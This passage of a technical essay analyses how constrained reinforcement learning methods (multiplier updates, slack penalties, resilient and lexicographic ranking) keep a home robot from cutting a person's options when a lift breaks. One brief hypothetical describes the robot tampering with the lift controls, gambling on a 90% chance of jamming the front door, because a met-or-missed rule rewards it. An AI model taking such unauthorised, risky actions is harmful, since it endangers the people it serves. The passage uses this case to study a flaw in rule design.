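After 100 rounds of ESCORT, an uncapped multiplier stands at 109. If someone then repairs the lift, ESCORT gives 5 bits, 1 above the floor, so the multiplier falls by 1 per round. It takes 101 rounds to reach 8, where CLEAR scores as well as ESCORT. In that time the robot forgoes about 800 points of housework, although CLEAR would have met the floor from the first day.

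Control engineers call this integral windup. A controller keeps adding up an error that no available action can remove, and must work off the total once the obstacle is gone. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the standard multiplier update is integral control of the constraint, since it changes the penalty by a multiple of the current error. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the multiplier as a memory of past deficits and notes that keeping it from falling below zero limits how much credit an agent can build up. The effect is lopsided in the lift example, where a year of 5-bit rounds leaves the multiplier at 0 but 100 bad rounds leave it at 109.

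This form of windup occurs only if the multiplier keeps changing while the robot works, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. If the multiplier changes only during training, the same delay can appear when the training environment changes.

A smaller constant step size doesn't shorten the delay, because it slows the rise and the fall equally. Steps that shrink over time lengthen the delay. With a step of 1/k at update k, the robot needs 19 updates to reach ESCORT, and 100 rounds later the multiplier is only 9.9. By then the steps are so small that the multiplier takes 687 rounds after the repair to fall back to 8.

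### PID control, leaks and resets

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the running total, one proportional to the current error and one that depends on how fast the error is changing. This is PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, with the running total as the integral term. In a simulated robot task, it damped the oscillations of the cost around its limit and greatly reduced violations, but that limit was reachable. With an unreachable floor, the integral term still grows forever, and the derivative term is zero whenever the shortfall is constant.

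If the lift robot adds 10 times the current shortfall to the running total, it picks ESCORT in round 2 instead of round 5, which is better for the person. After 100 rounds of ESCORT and a repair, it takes about 85 rounds to first return to CLEAR, then alternates between CLEAR and ESCORT for about 20 more, so the total delay is about the same as before.

What does shorten the delay is to let old shortfalls fade. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term usually grows rapidly when the constraint is very tight and the first policy is unsafe, and replaces the running total with a weighted average. If the shortfall stays at 1 bit, the average settles at 1. Zuo and colleagues get a similar effect by shrinking the multiplier slightly before each update:

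λ_{k+1} = max(0, (1 − ημ)λ_k + η(f − B(π_k))).

With η = 1 and μ = 0.1, the multiplier in the broken-lift example levels off at 10 and the robot stays with ESCORT. After the repair, it switches to CLEAR within two rounds, but a small violation remains permanently. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that with this kind of regularisation the shortfall at the optimum equals μλ. After the repair the multiplier falls and then hovers around 2, so the person ends up about 0.2 bits short on average, even though the robot could meet the floor exactly. A larger μ also changes the robot's behaviour before the repair. At μ = 0.2 it divides its time between CLEAR and ESCORT, and at μ = 0.3 it settles on CLEAR. The leak therefore sets an exchange rate, as a cap does, but the rate is harder to read off.

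Resetting the multiplier when the lift works again is quicker still. Resetting it to 0 sends the robot back to CHORES for at least two rounds, with the person at 3 bits instead of 4, but restoring the value from before the breakdown avoids that. If the robot resets by mistake while the lift is still broken, the person drops to 1 bit and the robot takes four rounds to get back to ESCORT.

Freezing the multiplier is probably the better option when the designer has a reliable test for infeasibility. If the robot stops updating the multiplier at 9 and resumes after the repair, it reaches CLEAR within two rounds. A cap of 9 would do the same here, but choosing 9 requires knowing that the last switch happens at 8.

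### One multiplier for each state

Ma and colleagues give every state its own multiplier, which a neural network learns along with the policy. If the state records whether the lift works, the multiplier for a broken lift can climb to 109 while the one for a working lift stays at, say, 3. After the repair, the robot uses the lower multiplier, so the windup from the broken lift doesn't carry over.

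The experiments used simulated robots with limits on speed or on dangerous actions, and did not test effects on any person's options. In one task, a robot had to reach buttons while avoiding obstacles, and at most 10% of its actions could be dangerous. The paper's method broke this limit in 3 of 100 test episodes. Two methods with a single multiplier, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, broke it in 52 and 66 episodes, even though their average rates of dangerous actions were close to 10%. The safer robot also had a lower return, 17.1 against 18.8 and 20.5.

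In one recorded episode, a moving block was in the robot's way and the multiplier rose above 2, the value that Ma and colleagues treat as infinite. The robot turned and waited. Once the block moved away, the multiplier dropped quickly and the robot continued.

The threshold of 2 comes from the ratio between the average gradients of the reward and the constraint in those tasks, so it doesn't transfer to other tasks. In the repaired lift example, any multiplier between 2 and 8 supports CLEAR, and a threshold of 2 would classify a reachable floor as infeasible. Counting housework in units a tenth the size would multiply all these numbers by ten. Ma and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and want a more accurate test. They also warn that continuing to optimise states where the constraint can't be met damages performance. This makes sense when one network serves all states, because the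 states whose penalties keep rising dominate its training.

### Unstable training

A primal-dual method can fail to settle even when the floor is reachable. Suppose the lift works and the floor is 4.5 bits. The best policy picks CLEAR and ESCORT half the time each, but no value of the multiplier singles out that mixture. The robot always prefers CLEAR when the multiplier is below 8 and ESCORT when it is above 8, and is indifferent at exactly 8. So the multiplier hovers around 8 and the person alternates between 4 and 5 bits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with fixed rewards and a strictly feasible policy, such switching meets the requirement on average over time. They also show that if the process is stopped, the policy in use at that moment may not meet the requirement.

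The guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners nevertheless deploy the last policy, which can oscillate, because storing every policy takes a lot of memory and any one of them may violate the constraints badly. Lu and colleagues add a penalty on the squared violation. On a small grid world, their method converged smoothly, while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. It doesn't solve the problem of an unreachable floor, because its multiplier also grows by a multiple of the shortfall at every update.

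With an unreachable floor and exact solutions, the oscillation stops because the multiplier passes 8 and never falls back below it. Learned policies have a different problem because they improve by gradient steps, and the gradient of the Lagrangian contains λ times the gradient of the option score. At a fixed learning rate, steps at λ = 109 are roughly twelve times as long as at λ = 9. Dividing the whole Lagrangian by 1 + λ keeps the steps bounded and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can't restore the weight of the task. At λ = 109, one task point counts the same as 0.009 bits, so a tiny error in the estimated option score can decide whether the robot folds laundry while escorting.

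The policy can also be slow to respond to the penalty, which adds to the problem. In a primal-dual run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier crossed its switching point after about 382,000 training rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000, and the multiplier kept growing in between.

Safety margins can also cause windup. Zuo and colleagues tighten the constraint early in training, when the agent knows little, and relax it later. Adding a 1.5-bit margin to the 4-bit floor would raise the target to 5.5 bits. Even a repaired lift allows only 5 bits, so the multiplier would climb until the margin had shrunk below 1 bit.

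### When the option score depends on the assistant's policy

Dual ascent works for ordinary constrained MDPs because the smallest value of D equals the best task reward among policies that meet the constraint. The difference between the two is called the duality gap, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a theorem that it is zero. The proof needs rewards and constraint scores that are fixed for each state and action. As Lu and colleagues explain, the total reward and total constraint score are then linear in the occupancy measure, so blending two occupancy measures blends their totals in the same proportion.

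Heitzig and Potham's option score lacks this property. Suppose the lift works, the floor is 4 bits and CLEAR takes so long that it earns only 4.5 points. CHORES, CLEAR and ESCORT give the person 8, 16 and 32 outcomes, and each set contains the previous one. If a coin toss scored the average of its two options' bits, tossing between CHORES and ESCORT would give 4 bits and 5 points, making it the best policy. Under the goal-based score with ζ = 2, the coin toss gives log₂(8 + 24 × ¼), or about 3.8 bits, and misses the floor. The best policy that meets the floor is then CLEAR, with 4.5 points.

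No value of the multiplier λ makes the robot choose CLEAR, because CLEAR beats CHORES only when λ is above 5.5 and beats ESCORT only when λ is below 4.5. Instead, λ hovers around 5, and the robot switches between CHORES, which breaks the floor, and ESCORT, which does no housework. The smallest value of D is 5 points, so the duality gap is half a point. Picking at random from the policies along the way doesn't help either, because that is the coin toss with 3.8 bits.

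Finding the best policy for a given penalty also gets harder. If the scores are fixed, the penalty turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with reward r + λb, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. If b changes with the policy, an algorithm that holds b constant while it improves the policy can get stuck. For example, a robot may have always ignored requests, and the person may have stopped making any. While the person's behaviour is held constant, being willing to fetch things adds no bits, so the robot never learns to offer it, however high the penalty.

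Some results still hold because they don't depend on linearity. The multiplier still grows without limit if every policy misses the floor by at least d. With a finite list of policies, a large enough multiplier still leads the robot to choose the one with the highest option score, as long as the designer scores each policy as a whole. With a continuous range of policies, there may be no such multiplier. If a small change of policy lowers the option score by x² bits and gains the robot x points, the robot will still give up a small amount of the person's options at any finite multiplier.

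D(λ) also remains an upper limit on the task reward of any policy that meets the floor, so the proof of infeasibility from round 3 still works. But the proof requires the true maximum of the Lagrangian. A learner stuck at a poor policy underestimates D and may declare a reachable floor impossible.

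## How far should the floor be relaxed?

A designer can decide in advance what each missing bit should cost, instead of letting an algorithm raise the penalty until something stops it. The usual tool is a slack variable s, an explicit amount by which the assistant may miss the floor. If c(s) is the cost of that slack in task points, the problem becomes

maximise R(π) − c(s) subject to B(π) ≥ f − s and s ≥ 0.

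Any policy is allowed if the slack s is large enough, so the problem has a solution even when the lift is broken. Slack lowers the score, so the best s for a given policy is that policy's shortfall, max(0, f − B(π)). The floor stays at f. When the assistant can't reach f, its behavior depends on how the slack penalty c grows with s.

### A fixed price per bit

The simplest penalty is linear, c(s) = ws, which deducts w points per bit. After the repair, the net scores are 10 − w for CHORES, 8 for CLEAR and 0 for ESCORT, so the robot picks CLEAR whenever w is above 2, as it would under a hard floor. While the lift is broken, the switching points are the same as they were for the multiplier: the robot picks CLEAR when w is between 2 and 8, and ESCORT when w is above 8. Setting w to 3 or 30 therefore produces the same behaviour for years, until the lift fails. The robot then carries on with most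 of the housework if w is 3, and accompanies the person if w is 30.

Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if it leaves the solution unchanged whenever all the constraints can be met at once. *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) traces the idea to Eremin and Zangwill. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied it to controllers that plan a short way ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. Wu and Braatz (2024) explain why these controllers need soft constraints in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for $\ell_1$ penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*. If a disturbance pushes the system to a point where no plan satisfies the limits, the solver returns nothing and the controller has no command to send.

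The result that Wu and Braatz use requires much the same condition as the fixed penalties in the previous section. The penalty weight w must exceed the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier, and the original problem must have a solution. To prove this for a single floor, let R* be the best task reward among policies that meet the floor, and λ* an optimal multiplier. If there is no duality gap, R(π) + λ*(B(π) − f) is at most R* for every policy. A policy with shortfall s therefore has a task reward of at most R* + λ*s. Subtracting the penalty ws leaves at most R* − (w − λ*)s, which is less than R* if w is above λ*. For the repaired lift, the smallest optimal multiplier is 2.

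The proof requires only that the assistant never gain w or more points per missing bit by falling below the floor. A fixed penalty per missing bit can therefore work even when there is a duality gap. In the earlier example with a working lift, where CLEAR earned only 4.5 points and option scores depended on the policy, no multiplier made the robot choose CLEAR. A penalty above 5.5 points per missing bit does, because, unlike a multiplier, it gives no credit for bits above the floor, and that credit made ESCORT attractive. However, no finite penalty is exact in the earlier case where the assistant gains x points by giving up x² bits.

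Exactness guarantees nothing when no policy meets the floor, but Wu and Braatz's derivation helps explain what happens then. It shows that softening the problem limits each multiplier to between zero and the penalty weight on its constraint. A fixed penalty weight of 5 therefore leads to the same choice as an automatically adjusted multiplier that has reached a cap of 5. As the penalty weight grows, the solution approaches the one with the least total violation, according to Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023).

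### Trial and error in normal times

Wu and Braatz call the rule for choosing the penalty for violating a constraint impractical, because nobody knows the optimal multiplier beforehand. Kerrigan and Maciejowski's method computes a lower bound for the penalty by solving a series of linear programs, but it is complicated, and the designer must specify a bounded region of states in advance. Wu and Braatz suggest tuning the penalty like the other weights. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* likewise describes trial and error as the usual way to choose how far to soften constraints.

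Trial and error is a poor way to set the penalty for falling below an option floor. In a building with a working lift, every penalty above 2 passes the same tests. To see any difference, the designer has to think of the right breakdowns and simulate them. Setting a huge penalty to be safe can also be a mistake, and *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example of how a large linear penalty can be detrimental.

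### Squaring the shortfall

A quadratic penalty, c(s) = ½ks², is light for small shortfalls and heavy for large ones. The marginal penalty is ks. While the lift is broken, switching from ESCORT to CLEAR gains the robot 8 points per bit of added shortfall. If k = 6 and the penalty applies to the mean shortfall of a randomised policy, the robot shifts towards CLEAR until 6s = 8, which leaves a mean shortfall of 4/3 bits. It then chooses ESCORT two-thirds of the time and CLEAR the rest.

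After the repair, CHORES still earns 2 points for each bit that the person loses compared with CLEAR. The penalty for a very small shortfall is almost zero, so the robot lets the shortfall grow until ks = 2. This leaves a shortfall of 2/k, or a third of a bit for k = 6. Raising k shrinks the shortfall but never removes it, which is why Wu and Braatz say that a quadratic penalty needs an infinite weight to be exact.

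Both mixtures depend on averaging the shortfall before squaring it. But someone who wants to go out needs to know whether the robot is coming along, and a two-thirds chance is awkward to plan around. If the designer instead squares the shortfall on each draw and then averages, mixing has no advantage, and with k = 6 the robot picks ESCORT before the repair and CLEAR after it.

The designer can also add the two penalties together. The linear part ensures that the assistant meets the floor whenever it can, and the quadratic part penalizes each further unit of shortfall more than the last.

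| Cost of a mean shortfall of s bits | While the lift is broken | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5s | CLEAR, 2 bits | CLEAR, 4 bits |
| 9s | ESCORT, 3 bits | CLEAR, 4 bits |
| 3s² | ESCORT ⅔, CLEAR ⅓, 2.67 bits | CLEAR ⅔, CHORES ⅓, 3.67 bits |
| 3s + 3s² | ESCORT, 3 bits | CLEAR, 4 bits |

### Choosing the relaxation together with the policy

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) studies agents whose designers don't know which limits are achievable. The agent learns a policy and how far to relax the limits at the same time. The term "resilient" comes from ecology, where it describes systems that survive disruption by changing how they operate.

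Let V(s) be the best task reward after the floor drops by s bits. Ding and colleagues prove that V never falls as s grows, and that each further bit of relaxation adds no more reward than the one before. With the lift broken, V is 0 at s = 1, 8 at s = 2 and 10 at s = 3. They look for the relaxation at which the marginal cost equals the marginal reward:

c′(s) = V′(s).

They call this point a resilient equilibrium. At a corner of V, such as s = 2, the marginal cost only has to lie between V's slopes on either side. If the cost is strictly convex, the marginal cost rises and the marginal reward falls as s grows, so there is exactly one equilibrium. (They formally define the cost as concave, but the argument needs a convex one, and their examples use squares.) For the cost 3s² in the broken building, the equilibrium is the 4/3-bit shortfall shown in the table. The method also allows a negative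 s, which tightens a limit that was too loose.

Finding the equilibrium directly would require knowing V. Ding and colleagues avoid this by showing that the solution of the slack problem is always an equilibrium. Their algorithm ResPG-PD starts with a uniformly random policy, no relaxation and a multiplier λ of zero. It then repeats three updates with step size η:

1. Shift the policy towards actions with a higher long-run total of task reward plus λ times the constraint score, while staying close to the current policy.
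2. Change the relaxation s by η(λ − c′(s)).
3. Change λ by η(f − s − B(π)).

The algorithm also keeps s and λ within set ranges. The second update relaxes the floor whenever the multiplier exceeds the marginal cost of relaxing. The third applies the usual multiplier update to the relaxed floor. In the broken building with cost 3s², the updates balance at s = 4/3 and λ = 8. The multiplier stops growing there because the robot can reach the relaxed floor of 2.67 bits.

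The convergence proofs assume that some policy meets some relaxed version of the limits with a margin. This is much weaker than the usual Slater condition, since the relaxation can be as large as necessary. For example, if the floor drops by 2 bits, ESCORT stays 1 bit above it even when the lift is out of order.

After T iterations of ResPG-PD with a step size of 1/√T, the average loss relative to the best solution and the average violation of the relaxed limits both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of states. These results cover only averages, so Ding and colleagues add a second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, which takes a provisional step and uses the gradients found there for the real one. Its latest policy gets within ε of the best solution after a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε². This guarantee needs a strongly convex penalty for relaxing the limits,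 with a smooth gradient, as well as a positive chance of starting in every state and a single optimal pattern of visits to the states. A penalty of 3s + 3s² is strongly convex, unlike a linear one.

Neither guarantee limits how far the person ends up below the original floor. If the penalty for relaxing the floor is low enough, the assistant can meet both guarantees and still leave the person with almost no options.

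### What the experiments measured

None of the three experiments involves a person or an option score. The first uses a random constrained MDP with 20 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Ding and colleagues set a threshold of 8 when the highest attainable total was 5.56, so any solution had to relax it by at least 2.44. They applied a penalty of αs² for relaxing the threshold by s, and tried α values of 0.03, 0.2 and 1. ResOPG-PD converged to the reference solution in all three cases, while ResPG-PD oscillated when α was 0.03. Larger penalties led to less relaxation, as expected from the theory.

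In the second experiment, an agent moves between three locations and should spend as much time as possible at the main one. It must also reach a discounted total of at least 7 at the second location, where each step counts 1, and at least 9 at the third, where each step counts 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's total discounted time is 10, so meeting both requirements would take 145% of it. Both algorithms relaxed the two requirements by different amounts, depending on how hard each was to meet.

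In the third experiment, Ding and colleagues put the same requirements on a robot in a 10 by 10 grid and compared ResOPG-PD with a version that couldn't relax anything. Without relaxation, the robot never monitored the main area, but with relaxation at α = 0.08, it divided its time among all three areas and earned more task reward. The lift robot behaves much like the unrelaxed version when its multiplier passes 8, since it drops the housework. The relaxed policy is clearly more sensible for a monitoring robot, but when the compromise would reduce a person's options, it is less obvious that dropping the housework is a failure.

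### Does this suit a person's options?

Ding and colleagues consider limits that nobody knows how to set, such as each user's share of a budget. An option floor might be a similar guess. If the designer picked 4 bits because it seemed about right, and preserving the last tenth of a bit would leave half the housework undone, relaxing the floor slightly is reasonable. But if the 4 bits were a promise to the person, it seems wrong to reconsider it whenever the task becomes more rewarding.

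Under this method, the person's options depend on the scale of the task reward. Suppose all the task points double, perhaps because someone now pays more for the housework, while the penalty stays at 3s². In the broken building, the robot stops mixing and picks CLEAR every time, so the person drops from 2.67 bits to 2. In the repaired building, the shortfall doubles from a third of a bit to two-thirds. Both changes happen even though nothing about the person or the building has changed. Linear penalties have the same weakness, since a penalty of 9 points per bit no longer makes the robot choose ESCORT once a bit is worth 16 points to it. A designer who rescales the task reward has to rescale the penalty too.

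There is also a mathematical obstacle, because the proof that V has diminishing returns needs fixed constraint scores, and option scores often aren't fixed. Take the working lift again, with CLEAR at 4.5 points and the goal-based score with ζ = 2. Suppose the robot always picks CHORES and considers switching to CLEAR with a small probability u. The switch loses 5.5u points and adds only about 1.44u² bits, so at any finite weight on the option score, a small enough u lowers the total. A learner that improves its policy in small steps can therefore stay at CHORES even when a weight above 5.5 points per bit makes CLEAR the best policy overall. A higher weight shrinks the range of u where switching lowers the total but doesn't eliminate it.

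### Who sets the price?

The developer, the company that rents out the robot and the person it helps would probably choose different prices. The company earns money from the housework, and the person bears the loss of options, so letting the company choose alone looks like a bad arrangement. But few people could say how many task points a bit is worth to them. It would be easier to ask what the robot should do if the lift fails. Someone who wants to be accompanied has in effect named a price above 8, and someone who would rather have the hallway cleared and most of the housework done has named one between 2 and 8. (Whether the person has consented to a lower floor at all is a separate question, which belongs with handing back control.)

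One objection is that putting any numerical weight on a person's options treats those options as something to sell. The reply is that a robot in a building with a broken lift has to trade housework against options somehow. A capped multiplier also makes this trade, at a rate that someone may have picked to keep training stable. An auditor can at least inspect an explicit weight, work out that the behaviour changes at 2 and at 8, and ask why the designer chose 5. I think this reply is right, but being able to challenge the weight doesn't make it fair. The auditor also needs to know the scale of the task points to interpret the number.

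### Should the last bit cost more?

A linear penalty is the same for a fall from 4 bits to 3 as for a fall from 1 bit to 0. Both falls halve the number of outcomes, but a person who goes from sixteen to eight still has plenty to choose from, while one who goes from two to one has no choice left. This is a good reason to penalize falls near zero more heavily. With a floor of 4 bits, a penalty of 3s², where s is the shortfall in bits, adds 3, 9, 15 and 21 points for the successive bits lost.

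However, the logarithm already gives extra weight to people with few options. Losing the first bit removes eight outcomes and losing the last removes only one, so if every bit carries the same penalty, the penalty per lost outcome is eight times as large for the last bit as for the first. Whether that is enough is a judgement about what options are worth to people, which the mathematics of penalties can't settle. A designer who wants a steeper penalty, but not the permanent small shortfall that a purely squared one causes, can use tiers, for example 3 points for the first missing bit and 9 for each one after that. With these tiers, the lift robot picks ESCORT during the breakdown and CLEAR after the repair.

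The shape of the penalty also affects how a shortfall is divided among several people. Suppose the robot serves two residents who must lose 2 bits between them. At 9 points per bit, the penalty is 18 however they share the loss. If the penalty is instead 3s² for each resident's shortfall s, the total is 6 when they split the loss equally and 12 when one resident takes all of it. Wu and Braatz note that linear penalties can lead to sparse solutions. With one floor per resident, this could mean that one person absorbs the whole shortfall while everyone else stays exactly at the floor.

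### How a temporary relaxation becomes permanent

A fixed penalty doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so if the robot recalculates its slack each round, it returns to CLEAR in the first round after the repair. The uncapped multiplier kept it at ESCORT for about a hundred rounds. The danger comes from storing the relaxed floor and reusing it in later rounds.

A developer can make a learned relaxation permanent by accident. Suppose a developer trains the robot while the lift is broken, with a penalty of 3s², and then freezes the result, which leaves the robot with a floor of 2.67 bits. After the lift is repaired, CHORES gives 3 bits and satisfies that floor, so the robot stops clearing the hallway. The person stays at 3 bits, although 4 were available for a loss of 2 task points.

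Floors based on the recent past drift in a similar way. Under a rule that the person must have at least as many options as last month, a month of ESCORT leaves them with 3 bits, so 3 becomes the new floor. When the lift comes back, CHORES meets that floor and next month's baseline is 3 again, so the rule never requires the robot to restore the fourth bit.

The simplest protection is to store the floor f where neither the learning algorithm nor the assistant can change it, and to record each relaxation separately with its size, reason and expiry date. When a relaxation expires, the original floor applies again unless someone renews the relaxation.

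A limit on the accumulated shortfall would catch relaxations that are small but long-lasting. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) offers a precedent from control engineering. It relaxes the starting point of each plan, with a penalty, and bounds the cumulative constraint violation even when disturbances can be arbitrarily large. The method focuses on systems that are stable without control, but a broken lift doesn't repair itself, so the person's total shortfall grows by at least 1 bit per round and no policy can bound it. ESCORT would reach a limit of 30 bits after 30 rounds, and CLEAR after 15. Reaching the limit can't restore the person's options, but it can force someone to review the case.

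It also matters whether the assistant is still penalized for the shortfall. If the designer lowers the floor to 2 bits during the breakdown, the robot picks CLEAR and earns 8 points per round. It would earn the same after the repair under the original floor, so it gains nothing from a working lift. If the floor stays at 4 bits and the penalty is 5 points per missing bit, the robot still picks CLEAR but nets −2 points per round, so a robot that plans ahead has a reason to report the fault.

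## Should the person's options come before everything else until the floor is restored?

However large the penalty for a missing bit, enough housework will outweigh it. A designer who finds that unacceptable can rank the two aims instead of trading one off against the other. Under lexicographic priority, the assistant first finds the policies with the highest option score, then picks the one among them with the most task reward. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by the second letter only when the first letters match. In the broken building, this rule selects ESCORT immediately, and doubling all the task points makes no difference. An uncapped multiplier also leads to ESCORT, but only after a few rounds.

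### Three codings of the same instruction

"Options first" doesn't specify whether bits above the floor count. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses a thresholded ranking, in which gains beyond a set level stop counting. With an option floor f, the robot ranks policies by min(B(π), f) and breaks ties by R(π). While the lift is broken, no action reaches the floor of 4 bits, so the robot compares policies by their full B(π) and picks ESCORT. After the repair, CLEAR gives 4 bits and ESCORT gives 5, but both count as 4, so the robot picks CLEAR because it earns more points.

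A designer might instead rank policies by whether they meet the floor. While the lift is broken, CHORES, CLEAR and ESCORT all fail to meet it, so they tie. The robot then picks CHORES because it has the highest task reward, just as a robot with no floor would. That leaves the person with 1 bit, the worst result for them of the three.

| What the robot ranks first | While the lift is broken | After the repair |
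|---|---|---|
| Option score | ESCORT, 3 bits | ESCORT, 5 bits |
| Option score, clipped at 4 bits | ESCORT, 3 bits | CLEAR, 4 bits |
| Whether the policy meets the floor | CHORES, 1 bit | CLEAR, 4 bits |

The flaw in the met-or-not coding is easy to miss because the coding gives the same result as the clipped score whenever the lift works. A flat 100-point penalty for missing the floor has the same flaw, since all three actions incur it.

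Scoring the floor only as met or missed also favours gambles. Suppose the robot could tamper with the lift's controls, with a 10% chance of giving the person 4 bits and a 90% chance of jamming the front door and leaving them with none. Only tampering could meet the floor, so the robot tampers. The person gets 0.4 bits on average, whereas ESCORT would have given them 3 bits for certain.

Ranking by the score itself can be too strict. Suppose the robot can run some washing while it escorts the person, which makes it slightly late for a few errands. This variant gives the person 2.95 bits and earns 7 points. Under strict priority, the robot still picks ESCORT, giving up the 7 points to gain the person 0.05 bits, a rate of 140 points per bit. With a tolerance of 0.1 bit, the robot treats any action within 0.1 bit of the best as tied with it. If it has to pick a single action, it picks the variant.

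The designer also has to decide where the tolerance applies. If the robot accepts anything within 0.1 bit of the best clipped score, it may settle for 3.9 bits after the repair, when it could have met the floor. A safer rule is

B(π) ≥ min(f, B* − τ),

where B* is the best attainable level and τ is the tolerance. This requires 2.9 bits while the lift is broken and the full 4 bits after the repair, because B* is then 5.

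### Learning a ranking by trial and error

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present two families of algorithms that learn such rankings. The value-based family keeps a table Q_i for each aim i. The entry Q_i(s,a) estimates the discounted total that the agent will collect for that aim if it takes action a in state s. To choose an action, the agent filters the list:

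1. Start with every action available in the current state.
2. Keep those whose Q₁ is within τ of the highest Q₁.
3. Of these, keep those whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest remaining Q₂.
4. Pick one of the survivors at random.

Now and then the agent ignores the filter and tries a random action, so that it keeps learning. One of the update rules for the lower-ranked aim is

Q₂(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q₂(s,a) + α[r₂ + γ max Q₂(s′,a′)].

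Here α is the learning rate, r₂ is the task reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum covers only the actions a′ that remain after step 2 in s′. If it covered all actions, the robot's estimate would include 10 points from CHORES tomorrow, although the ranking will rule CHORES out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite MDP, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Taken literally, the condition on τ excludes exact ties, but task reward matters only when there is a tie, so they presumably mean the smallest nonzero gap. Designers rarely know this gap in advance. For any τ, the discounted total of the top aim eventually falls short of the best possible total by at most τ/(1 − γ). The agent can use up the whole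 tolerance again in every round, so this limit is larger than τ; with γ = 0.9, it is 10τ.

The policy-based algorithms adjust the policy directly, using a Lagrange multiplier to maximise task reward subject to B(π) ≥ k − τ, where k is the option score that the policy has already reached. Learning rates of different sizes let the option score settle first, then the multiplier, then the task. Because the target is based on a score already reached, the policy can always meet it, and the multiplier need not grow forever. With τ = 0.1 and the original three actions, the target in the broken building is 2.9 bits instead of 4. The multiplier settles at 8, and the robot picks ESCORT 90% of the time and CLEAR the rest.

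Neither family caps the option score at the floor f, but a designer can do that beforehand by using min(b(s,a), f) as the reward for the highest-priority aim, where b(s,a) is the option score for a round, in bits. The proofs again assume fixed rewards, so they don't cover option scores that change with the assistant's own policy.

Skalse and colleagues recommend lexicographic learning for designers who want a policy to be as safe as possible but don't know what level of safety is attainable. Their lexicographic agents minimised a safety cost first and then maximised reward. They compared these agents with three constrained methods, including the capped-multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues, on three simulated tasks with ten runs each. The tasks measured physical safety and didn't involve any person's options.

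In a grid world with unsafe squares and a 10% chance of a random move at each step, a value-based lexicographic agent was the safest of all but never earned any reward, which can happen when safety has strict priority. Two policy-based versions earned more reward than any of the constrained methods and were about as safe as two of them. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the same two versions reduced the cost so aggressively that they earned less reward than the value-based agent, which was also quite safe.

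The third task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but the agents still got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since the agent improves on the second aim when the first is too hard. For an option floor, this would be a bad way to fail, because a robot that can't learn to protect the person's options would go back to the housework, just as it does under the met-or-not coding.

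### Thresholds are harder to learn

An option floor is a threshold rather than a tolerance, so it may be impossible to meet. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with one traveller who wants a trip to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time, and another who wants to arrive within 30 minutes. A driver can always satisfy the first traveller, but there may be no route fast enough for the second.

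Their paper identifies a new kind of task on which thresholded lexicographic Q-learning fails. This is an older group of methods that apply thresholds or slacks to Q values. In the paper's example, an agent in a small maze has the main aim of reaching a goal square and the secondary aim of avoiding penalty squares. It earns a reward for the main aim only when it arrives. If later rewards count for less, only the last move into the goal reaches the threshold, so the agent ignores the penalties everywhere else. If later rewards count in full, every action that keeps the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the agent never has to go there. A robot that must restore the floor "eventually" could put off restoring it in the same way.

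According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues had already found that the method can fail on tasks where rewards for the main aim accumulate along the way, because it ignores what the agent has already received. A floor on the discounted average of a person's options has this structure, since whether the robot can allow a round at 3 bits without breaching the floor depends on the rounds before it.

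Their own method adjusts the policy step by step. Each step moves the policy in the direction that improves the most important aim still below its threshold. If this would harm a higher-ranked aim that has already reached its threshold, the method turns the step to within 90° − Δ of the direction that improves the protected aim. The margin Δ is needed because a step at exactly 90° can still lower the protected aim unless the step is tiny.

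In a maze where the agent collected penalties for the main aim along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes. In a maze with the reward at the goal, 4 of 10 runs did. In a third test, the agent had to find a particular leaf in a tree with six kinds of reward. The method found it with a suitable Δ but not with Δ = 0, and thresholded Q-learning also failed. These results improve on methods that failed completely, but 4 runs in 10 is far too few for a robot that someone depends on. None of the tests involved a person's options.

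The projection method has a further problem when the floor cannot be reached. The option score is then always the most important aim below its threshold, so the method never uses the task's direction. The robot learns to escort the person but never learns to fold laundry on the way, even if the person would lose nothing by it. Replacing the floor with the best level reached so far, as in the policy-based algorithms of Skalse and colleagues, would fix this.

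Tercan and Prabhu also describe a simpler procedure for several ranked limits. The designer tests whether some policy meets the most important limit, then adds the next, and continues until no policy meets them all. If each resident had a separate floor, somebody would have to rank the residents, and the floors of those ranked lowest would be the first to go unprotected.

### Below the floor, the robot becomes an option maximiser

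The main objection to strict priority is that it brings back the behaviour the floor was meant to prevent. Clipping stops the robot from pursuing options above 4 bits, but the person stays below 4 bits until someone repairs the lift. Until then, the robot acts as if only the person's options mattered. This affects the people with the fewest options, who may also have the most reason to want something other than more options.

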